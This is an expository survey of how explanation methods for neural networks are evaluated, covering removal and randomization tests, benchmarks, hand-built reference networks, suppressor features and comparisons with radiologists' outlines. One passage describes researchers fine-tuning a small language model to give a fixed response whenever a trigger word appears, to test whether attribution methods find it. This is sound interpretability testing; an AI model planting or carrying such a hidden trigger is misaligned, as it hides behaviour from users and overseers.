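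ROAR also has a serious limitation, because the retrained network is not the one the heatmap was meant to explain. In the max example, a model retrained without x₁ would use x₂. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that features can be redundant, but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels informed the original model. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a method for explaining why a model chose one class over another, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset.

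Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration supports the second reading. They generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four carried information about the label, and all 16 shared a source of noise. They then deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy soon fell when they did not retrain the model, which they count as a mistake by the deletion test, but with retraining it held up until they began deleting the informative features.

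But the original model did use the 12 uninformative features. Solving the least-squares problem for their data gives weights proportional to a − c·d, where a and d hold the strengths of the signal and the shared noise in each feature, and c is a constant that is generally not zero. An uninformative feature has no signal but still gets the weight −c·d, because the model uses it to cancel noise in the other features. Deleting it therefore damages the model, so the deletion test was correct about the model. Because ROAR was correct only about the data, it is the wrong test for someone who wants to know how an existing model works.

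*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR and ROAD, a later removal test, are persistently biased towards blurry maps. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can probably recover more from an image with scattered holes than from one with a whole region missing. Hooker and colleagues observed that their two winning variants tended to remove whole objects, which may partly explain why those variants did well.

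### Small changes to the input

One common stability test computes

L(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖,

where e(x) is the explanation of the output at x and the maximum runs over inputs x′ close to x. This is the largest change in the explanation per unit change in the input. Another version, sensitivity, leaves out the division and takes the largest change in the explanation over all perturbations up to a fixed size. Software can't try every nearby input, so in practice it samples some and reports the worst it finds.

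An explanation method can get a bad stability score because of the model it explains. For example, the max function outputs 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), which are only 0.014 apart. The gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second, a distance of 1.41, so the ratio of the two distances is 100. The gradient is very unstable by this measure, but it is correct at both points because the model switches from one feature to the other. Averaging the gradient over a wider neighbourhood would give about (1/2, 1/2) at both points, which is far more stable but does not describe the model exactly at either point.

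A good score shows only that similar images get similar maps, not that the maps are faithful. A poor score is a reason not to read much into the details of a single map, whether the instability comes from the method or the model.

### Scrambling the model

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no model or training data, but in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found its output strikingly similar to that of some saliency methods. A map of edges can look like a good explanation simply because the edges belong to the object that the label names. The researchers therefore proposed changing the model and checking whether the saliency map changes too.

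"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The main version of the first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing until no trained weights remain. It computes a new map for the same image at each stage. If the maps stay similar to the original throughout, the method cannot be showing what the network learned. The second test uses a network trained on shuffled labels. The paper's network memorized the shuffled labels of more than 95% of its training images, but its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If its map is the same as that of a network trained on the true labels, the map doesn't depend on the relation between images and labels.

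Adebayo and colleagues tried these tests on an Inception network trained on ImageNet and on smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods did not change, no matter how much of the network was random.

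Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input had mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized the weights in several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included, it dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is meaningless, and a viewer could easily mistake the map for a genuine explanation.

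### Criticism of the randomization test

These results became a common reason to reject Guided Backpropagation, but later work found several ways a reasonable method can fail and a useless one can pass.

The choice of task can affect a test that compares a method's maps for trained and untrained networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and an untrained one may well do the same, so their correct maps could be similar. They designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a fixed group of classes. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for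 the untrained one, as did the plain gradient. They present example maps rather than scores over many images, but the examples do show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training.

The way of measuring similarity matters at least as much. Adebayo and colleagues used, among other measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a patch in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that unrelated noise comes out best. Two noisy maps have a covariance near zero, so the index is close to zero and the method seems highly sensitive to the model. Gradients of deep networks are themselves noisy, which gives the plain gradient an advantage that has nothing to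 do with faithfulness.

In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), two measures of map similarity diverged widely for a small medical-image network. After complete randomization, the network's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which looks like a clear failure. It looks like a clear pass when judged by the top tenth of patches, which overlapped the original top tenth by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor choice here because it is high for any two smooth maps without negative values.

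Binder and colleagues also object that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the model's behaviour intact. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for its 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, and a method could do better on the test only by becoming less faithful.

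This helps to explain why removal tests and randomization tests conflict. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on this test, although it does much worse under randomization. They don't treat the removal test as perfect, and its result doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation's maps depend on the model. A map of edges can locate the object, and blurring the object lowers the output whether or not the map depended on the model. The argument about untouched lower layers also can't explain maps that stay the same when every layer is random.

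*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two repairs to the randomization test. One averages over noisy samples to reduce noise in the result. The other drops the similarity measure and checks how much more complex the map becomes after full randomization. Researchers still use the original test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, treats it as a complementary diagnostic. It tests SplitLRP, a method that passes relevance scores back through a network, and reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps before and after randomizing the last three layers of VGG16. The convolutional layers kept their trained weights, so this doesn't show that the maps ignore everything the network learned.

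Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only for a yes-or-no answer. If a method's maps stay the same after the model's weights are completely randomized, on several tasks and by several measures, the method is unsuitable for finding faults in what a model has learned. Passing the test establishes much less, since a program that seeded a random-number generator with the model's weights and coloured the pixels at random would pass easily.

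### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions, because the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers make similar errors, and gives the maps that survive randomization as one example.

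Its own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activations. One experiment used BERT, a language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted whether a review was positive much better than guessing, which would normally count as evidence that the model had learned to represent sentiment. But the results for every layer were statistically indistinguishable from those of probes on copies of BERT with random weights. The words in a review reveal much of its sentiment, and random layers preserve that information.

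The paper proposes to compare each finding with an explicit alternative. The researcher chooses a statistic T, such as the accuracy of the probe, and computes it for the trained network. They then repeat the whole analysis on B networks that lack the mechanism in question, for instance because their weights are random. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of alternative networks with T at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

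With 20 alternative networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The choice of alternative determines what a result means. Comparing against networks with random weights shows what the architecture and input provide alone, while comparing against partly trained networks can show when a mechanism appeared. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies, so the proposed test doesn't reject everything.

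Comparing a trained network with random networks suits probes better than heatmaps. For attributions, the paper suggests using the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of intervening on the features. A perfect explanation method would reach a correlation of 1 on the trained network and on every random network, because it would explain them all correctly. Every random network would then tie with the trained one, and the p-value would be 1. The comparison can test a claim about what training has added to the model, but an explanation method can be faithful without showing any difference between trained and random networks.

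According to the paper, random networks set a low bar, and the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. For example, for the max function at (1, 1), "the output is 1 because of x₁" and "the output is 1 because of x₂" fit equally well, since either feature is sufficient. More data of the same kind wouldn't decide between them. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, whereas a saliency map presents only one.

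### How far the metrics agree

Metrics that measure the same property well should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest test of this, a benchmark called LATEC. It applies 17 methods and 20 metrics to photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes, giving 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset. Eleven of the metrics are for faithfulness, six for stability and three for complexity, which is how concise an explanation is.

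Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks that each method on images received from different metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. The ranks did so in 44% of cases for faithfulness and 40% for stability. The metrics may also have agreed in the other cases, since a test on a handful of ranks can easily miss real agreement. The typical spread of a method's faithfulness ranks was about 3.4 places, compared with 4.9 for ranks drawn at random from 17, so the faithfulness metrics agreed only weakly.

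On images, two of the eleven faithfulness metrics ranked Guided Backpropagation first of the 17 methods, and ROAD ranked it last, so a researcher could pick a metric to support almost any opinion of it. The metrics agreed well on KernelSHAP, mostly ranking it near the bottom. They also tended to agree on Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. It did well on both faithfulness and stability, and Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first choice.

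The three complexity metrics agreed in every case, but metrics can agree because they share a flaw, and Klein and colleagues don't trust these. All three treat each pixel separately, so they rate a few scattered dots as simpler than one compact blob, even when a person would find the blob easier to read.

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues looked more closely at how the model affects the ranking of explanation methods. They ran 11 methods on ResNet-50 and on two transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. ViT-Base was trained on labelled images, and CLIP was trained to match images with text. They used ImageNet and ten sets of small medical images, and scored the methods with six metrics covering faithfulness, stability and the localization of relevant regions.

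A different method ranked first on each model. The table shows the average rank of four methods, calculated from the published results by weighting each dataset equally. A method that did no better than chance would have an average rank of 6.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4.6 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.4 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Occlusion | 5.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Random-direction Integrated Gradients | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.3 |

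Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time and records how far the output falls. Kowsar and colleagues included the bottom row as a lower bound. This control adds up gradients along random paths.

Kowsar and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the model, while Klein and colleagues found that they mostly carry over from one model to another. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Klein and colleagues name Grad-CAM and its relatives as an exception, and they left SmoothGrad out of the main benchmark. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are among the methods that shift most in rank in Kowsar and colleagues' newer study. Many of the gaps between methods are also small. On ResNet-50, less than one rank separates the top four, so it means little which of them came first. Grad-CAM's lead on ViT-Base is larger.

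Faithfulness and stability did not go together, as low infidelity often came with high sensitivity and vice versa. Infidelity barely differed between methods, while sensitivity varied widely. Occlusion had a sensitivity of zero on ResNet-50 but 0.467 on ViT-Base. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the zero to occlusion's fixed, non-random procedure, but the procedure is just as fixed on ViT-Base. A zero means the map didn't change at all when the image did, which is odd enough to suggest a measurement problem.

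Both benchmarks only compare methods with one another, so one method always ranks first, even if none is faithful. The control, which makes maps along random paths, shows how much this matters for medical images. On ImageNet, it came last on all three models, as it should. On the CT scans with ResNet-50, its average rank was 6.50, better than Grad-CAM's 7.78. Either Grad-CAM's maps of these scans are worse than the control's, or the six metrics don't measure how good a map of a CT scan is. The benchmark has no correct maps to compare against, so it can't show which explanation is right.

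## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Researchers can compare an explanation directly with the right explanation if they build the dataset or the model so that they know it in advance.

### Three ways to build a reference answer

One way to know the right explanation in advance is to generate data from a known rule and train a model on them. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) uses images of tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from the game Tetris, against several kinds of background noise. The right explanation is the location of the shapes.

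This answer shows where the data contains information about the label, but a trained model may not use all of it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network classified every training image correctly but used only the objects at the edge. A faithful heatmap would leave the centre blank, and would score lower against an answer that includes the central objects.

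Another way to get a reference explanation is to train a model simple enough to read, such as a logistic regression, and take the explanation from its terms. This explanation describes the model itself, which can be trained on real data.

Researchers can also build a network by hand, setting every weight so that it follows a rule they chose. The reference answer again describes the model, and it also describes the data if the inputs follow the same rule. However, the network may be unlike any that training would produce.

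### A readable model still leaves a choice

A logistic regression adds weighted features to get the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes. Suppose the log-odds are 2a − b, and one case has a = 0.5 and b = 3. Feature a contributes 2 × 0.5 = +1 and b contributes −3, so the log-odds are −2, which corresponds to a probability of about 12%. Feature b matters more to this output, although a has the larger weight.

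*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) proposes these contributions as the reference answer for logistic regression and for naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose log-odds are also a sum of terms. The explanation method then has to explain the log-odds rather than the probability, which is not a sum of separate contributions. Some benchmarks use the weights instead. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) objects that the weights are the same for every input, so they can only serve as a global explanation.

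Even among local answers there is a choice. The contributions +1 and −3 compare each feature with zero, while SHAP compares it with its average. If a averages 0 and b averages 2.5, the possible reference answers are:

| Reference answer | a | b | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | a |
| Contribution compared with zero | +1 | −3 | b |
| Contribution compared with the average | +1 | −0.5 | a |

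Each row is the correct answer to a different question. The middle row also depends on how the data is coded. If a programmer replaced b with b − 2.5 and adjusted the model's constant to match, every prediction would stay the same, but b's contribution would change from −3 to −0.5. A test that scores a method against the wrong row will mark correct explanations as errors.

### Scores on transparent tabular models

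Such a mismatch probably explains a strange result for SHAP in a comparison of four methods on 35 transparent models trained on 14 tabular datasets. The models were decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, and linear and logistic regressions. Besides LIME and SHAP, the researchers tested LINDA-BN, which fits a small network of conditional probabilities around the input, and ACV, which looks for the smallest set of features that preserves the prediction. They measured precision, the share of an explanation's top features that were also among the model's top features, and recall, the share of the model's top features that the explanation included.

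LIME and SHAP usually had high precision but lower recall. The features they ranked highest did matter, but they missed others that also mattered. LINDA-BN tended to have the opposite problem, because it gave many features similar scores. None of the four methods ranked all the features well. LIME did best on linear regressions, with perfect precision and recall on three datasets. It did poorly on naive Bayes, because a linear approximation can't capture that model's curved relationships. SHAP had excellent precision on decision trees but did poorly on linear and logistic regression.

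SHAP's low scores on linear models, which should be its easiest case, don't show that it explains them badly. The researchers took the features with the largest weights as the reference answer, whereas SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average. They acknowledge that the two measure different things.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, avoided the mismatch by converting each method's scores to the same kind of contribution before comparing them. If the model had a joint term for two features, they compared that term with the sum of the two features' scores. They tested 2,000 synthetic formulas and several models trained on real data, including generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature or small group of features. They measured error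 by cosine distance, which is 0 when the explanation and the reference answer point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

On the additive models for house prices, criminal defendants and credit applications, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.709 to 0.949. LIME did much better on additive neural networks for the same three datasets, with errors from 0.062 to 0.193. SHAP's low error is partly guaranteed because exact SHAP values match this reference answer by definition, so the test mainly shows that the software estimated those values accurately.

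On the synthetic formulas, every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether methods whose scores added up to nearly the right output had accurate individual scores. The rank correlation between these two kinds of accuracy varied from 0.2 to 1.0 across datasets and models, so a good match to the output is weak evidence of a good explanation.

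### An image classifier built by hand

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a convolutional network without any training. Its first layer detects small patterns of pixels, and later layers combine the detections by logical rules. Each unit's output is limited to between 0 and 1, so a few weights are enough to carry out a rule:

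- AND adds two inputs and subtracts 1, which gives 1 only if both are present.
- OR adds two inputs, and the limit keeps the result at 1 if both are present.
- NOT subtracts its input from 1.

The classes are combinations of these rules, such as "this pattern is in the top-left position" or "exactly one of these two patterns is present". Brandt and colleagues traced each class score back to the pixels to get the reference answer. AND and NOT pass their full influence to their inputs, while OR divides it among the inputs that are active.

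They ran 14 explanation methods on five versions of the network, with 16 test images for each class they used. Their main score, signed correctness, combines how close the attributions are to the reference answer with how much of the attribution falls on the right pixels, treating positive and negative contributions separately. The table compares this score with the deletion score for seven of the methods.

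| Method | Signed correctness (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Gradient × input | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.16 |

Deletion scores barely distinguish the methods. LIME scores the same as the gradient multiplied by the input, although their correctness differs by 0.49. The best-performing methods had an advantage, because for patterns that count in favour of a class, the reference answer is the detector's weights multiplied by the pixel values. The gradient multiplied by the input is nearly the same calculation, and so is Integrated Gradients when it starts from a black image.

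Some of the failures have clear causes. When a pattern counted only in one position, Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of it in the image, because it uses the last convolutional layer and a later layer filters by position. No method fully explained a class defined by the absence of patterns. Brandt and colleagues think a correct map should show where the missing pattern would have been, but many methods pass nothing back through inactive units.

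Zhang and colleagues used a hand-built network to test the deletion and insertion metrics. Their 17-layer network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour, so every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally. They ranked explanation methods by agreement with this reference answer and again by their deletion and insertion scores. The rank correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. They then added channels that made the network behave erratically on unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. The correlation fell to 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion, so the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to how well the methods matched the reference answer.

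The same test showed that a method's settings can determine whether it passes. Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey with RGB values of 20, but failed with the usual black baseline, which is hard to tell apart from the grey by eye.

### Unit tests for explanation methods

Unit tests check one small piece of a program's behaviour at a time. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanation methods. It pairs generated tabular data with hand-built networks that each do one thing, and adds tests with trained image and language models. All the methods did well on a network that computes a plain weighted sum, but other networks were harder to explain.

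In one such test, a yes-or-no feature c cancels the effect of a number x. Lee and colleagues compare this to a normal temperature reading, which is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. Suppose x alone would add 1 to the output and c removes it. They compute the reference answer by introducing x first and c second, so x gets +1 and c gets −1. Shapley values average over both orders. If c comes first, neither feature changes the output, so the averages are +1/2 for x and −1/2 for c, and even exact Shapley values would count as partly wrong.

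Estimating Shapley values by random sampling still gave the lowest error on this network, 0.055, compared with 0.175 for Integrated Gradients. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, but its error was 0.470. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods built on a linear regression struggle with non-linear models. That can't be the whole reason for KernelSHAP's high error, because its regression gives exact Shapley values for any model if it uses every set of features. The software probably used too few sets.

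The tests also exposed a fault in a popular software library, Captum. In one network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they don't affect the predicted probabilities and should get an attribution of zero. With an ordinary trained network, nobody would have known that zero was the right answer. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, gave these features an average squared attribution of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalization step in the wrong place. When they followed the recommendations of the original DeepLIFT paper, the error fell to zero.

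### A feature the model needs but that predicts nothing

A reference answer based on the data and one based on the model can conflict even when the model predicts perfectly. Suppose a model predicts y from two features, x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, where n is noise unrelated to y. The model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly.

The model needs x₂ to remove the noise, but x₂ alone carries no information about y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. At y = 1 and n = 0.5, the features are x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5, and their contributions are +1.5 and −0.5. Is the score of −0.5 for x₂ an error?

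*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the target, and finds that many popular methods do poorly by this standard. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) extend this criticism and call on researchers to formally define what makes an explanation correct, taking into account the data and the explanation's purpose. One criterion they propose is the statistical association property, which requires any feature with a significant non-zero score to be statistically related to the target. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all violate it.

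Their best argument is that readers can draw false conclusions from scores that are true of the model. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees "age" near the top of the explanation could conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease, or reject a sound model because it seems to rely on an irrelevant feature. Similarly, a reader could misjudge a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute in order to remove its influence from other features.

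A removal test would not reveal the problem either. Removing x₂ changes the output, as with the noise-cancelling features in Hooker and colleagues' data, so methods that credit x₂ score better on the test.

On the other side, Akhavan Rahnama holds that explanations must describe the model rather than the data. The strongest reason is that a reference answer based on the data is the same for every model, even if the models use different inputs. Here, the answer would be that x₁ matters and x₂ doesn't, both for the first model and for a second one that simply outputs x₁ and makes worse predictions. An engineer who believed this and disconnected the sensor for x₂ would ruin the first model but not affect the second. If x₂ stopped tracking the noise in x₁ after a change of equipment, only the first model would start to fail.

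Part of the dispute arises because "changing x₂" can mean two things. If the noise n changes, both features change together and the output stays at y, but if someone edits x₂ alone, the output changes. Haufe and colleagues mean the first kind of change when they write that such a model is invariant to x₂, whereas a method like LIME edits features separately.

The statistical association property also has a flaw, at least when researchers apply it to single features. Suppose y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone carries information about y, so neither can receive a score under the property, although together they determine y. Haufe and colleagues list finding unknown interactions of this kind as one of the purposes of explanations.

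Their broader demand doesn't depend on this property. They accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve a regulator, a doctor and a developer at once. The right score for x₂ is −0.5 for the developer but zero for a doctor looking for signs of disease. A benchmark has to specify which question it tests, and a method that does well on one may have to do badly on the other.

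*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method that transforms the weights of a local explanation, such as LIME's, to reduce the scores of suppressors. PatternLocal produced fewer false positives than other methods on the XAI-TRIS images. A "false positive" here is a score for a feature unrelated to the target, even if the model uses that feature, so some of the scores PatternLocal removes may correctly describe the model.

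### Watermarks that every model highlights

People often use heatmaps to check whether a model has learned a shortcut, which works only if the heatmap looks different when it has. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the data, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They trained convolutional networks on each version and applied five attribution methods.

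The networks trained on the uneven watermarks had learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. But the heatmaps for all the networks gave the watermark's pixels roughly twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the watermark region's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or merely common during training explained at most 3%.

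Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. When they reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high numbers but the picture stayed the same, two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than the same region of an unmarked image.

This is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark does not reveal a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the heatmaps are unfaithful, because a network trained without watermarks can still react to one. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87, when half the test images had them. Clark and colleagues also took the absolute value of every score, which hides a difference between the networks. The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in a network that has learned the shortcut, while there is no reason for it to favour either animal in the others.

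### Do the results carry over to larger models?

The usual objection to all these tests is that success on a simple model is weak evidence that a method will work on a large one. Brandt and colleagues used a tiny network with a handful of logical rules, and a logistic regression has no interactions. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection. They call a method faithful for a class of models only if it reaches a minimum score on every model in the class, so their test can refute a claim of faithfulness with one failure but can't prove it with any number of successes. Carmichael and Scheirer add that ordinary neural networks have more interactions than their test models, so a method that fails on the test models should not be expected to do well on those networks.

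Failure on a hand-built network counts against a method, but it doesn't always carry over to trained networks. In the test with cancelling features, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but only 0.060 on networks trained on the same data. For logical OR, the error of the gradient multiplied by the input fell from 3.287 to 0.066. The errors fell even though the trained networks followed the rules only approximately, which should have made them larger. For the cancelling features, Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network drives gradients to exactly zero, while training spreads the same behaviour over many units and lets some of the signal through.

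The cause of a failure is therefore the best predictor of whether it will recur. A method that can't handle interactions will probably do worse on a large network, which has more of them. A method that fails because one artificial unit has a gradient of zero may do better on one. A failure caused by an unsuitable reference answer, like SHAP's on linear regression, is not evidence of how the method performs on any model.

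Planting a known behaviour in a realistic model brings the test closer to real use. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They then measured the share of attribution that each method gave to that word. In the version that responded most reliably, the share was 100% for deleting one piece of text at a time, 67% for sampled Shapley values, 37% for LIME and 4% for Integrated Gradients. In a version trained less strictly, the methods ranked in the same order but none reached 8%. Either they all failed or that version's responses depended on more than the trigger, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities. Deletion also had an easy task, because there was no second trigger word that could still produce the response after the first was removed.

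## Comparing explanations with what experts point to

For models trained on real medical images, researchers usually use an expert's marks on the images as the reference answer. Many studies score a heatmap's plausibility by how closely it matches those marks, but researchers disagree about whether an explanation method should aim for a high score.

### From an outline to a score

An expert outlines the region that shows the finding. The evaluator then scales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and keeps only the pixels above a threshold. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Elangovan and Ting used the same measure to compare two heatmaps.

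Suppose the outline contains 100 pixels. The table scores the same heatmap at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Highlighted pixels | Of these, inside the outline | Pixels in at least one region | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 | 140 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |

The evaluator can more than double the score by changing the threshold, without changing the explanation. One common remedy is Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) instead tries thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and reports the best score. This score is generous because a doctor looking at a new X-ray has no outline to tune the threshold against.

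The pointing game needs no threshold. A heatmap counts as a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline, and the hit rate is the share of heatmaps that are hits. But the rest of the map doesn't affect the result, and a large outline is easier to hit than a small one.

A low IoU can mean that the heatmap missed the annotated region or that it covered the region and much else. In *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, a study of drowning diagnosis from CT scans, one network's heatmaps completely covered the annotated areas but had a median IoU of 0.14, so they were typically about seven times as large as those areas.

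Experts also draw different outlines. *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* merges four clinicians' outlines of each vertebral fracture into a single reference mask. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts picture the relevant region instead of outlining it, then estimate its overlap with the heatmap. They reported strong agreement in 74.7% of cases, but nobody else can check the regions they pictured.

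### Seven methods against radiologists

Several later studies have reused CheXlocalize, a chest X-ray benchmark from a 2022 study by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* summarizes the study for lay readers. The test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten findings as the reference answer. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which shows how closely experts agree.

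The researchers tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network generally did best, but its average IoU was 24.0% below that of the benchmark radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% below theirs. The radiologists' best average IoU was 0.720, for enlarged hearts, so a perfect score of 1 is not a realistic target. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists'.

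The classifier's accuracy was a poor indicator of the quality of its maps. It recognized support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's highest-scoring point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

Agreement was worst for small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings. For lung lesions, the IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists'. The researchers suspect the cause is Grad-CAM's coarse grid, in which each cell covers about 0.5% of the image. If a lesion fills a quarter of one cell and the map highlights the whole cell, the IoU is at most 0.25, even though the location is correct.

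The maps also agreed better with the outlines when the model was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. Part of this correlation arises because false alarms and missed findings were included and score zero, and confident predictions are more often right. When the researchers used hits on X-rays that did contain the finding, the link held for only four of the ten findings.

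It was unclear whether the model, the saliency method or both caused the poor agreement, which is the blame problem. Applying several methods to one model narrows down the cause a little. In *A novel hybrid transformer-based framework (H-ConvNeXt–Swin) to classify brain tumors using MRI*, the overlap with experts was 85.7% for Grad-CAM, 49.4% for saliency maps and 34.6% for Integrated Gradients. Because the model was the same, differences that large must come largely from the methods or the scoring, but they don't show which map is correct.

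### A baseline that ignores the patient

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on X-rays of pneumonia and pneumothorax (collapsed lung). They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which treats each pixel's value in the saliency map as a prediction of whether that pixel lies inside the expert's region and combines the results over all thresholds.

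As a control, they also scored the average of all the experts' regions in the training and validation images. This "average mask" is the same for every patient and uses neither the model nor the X-ray.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

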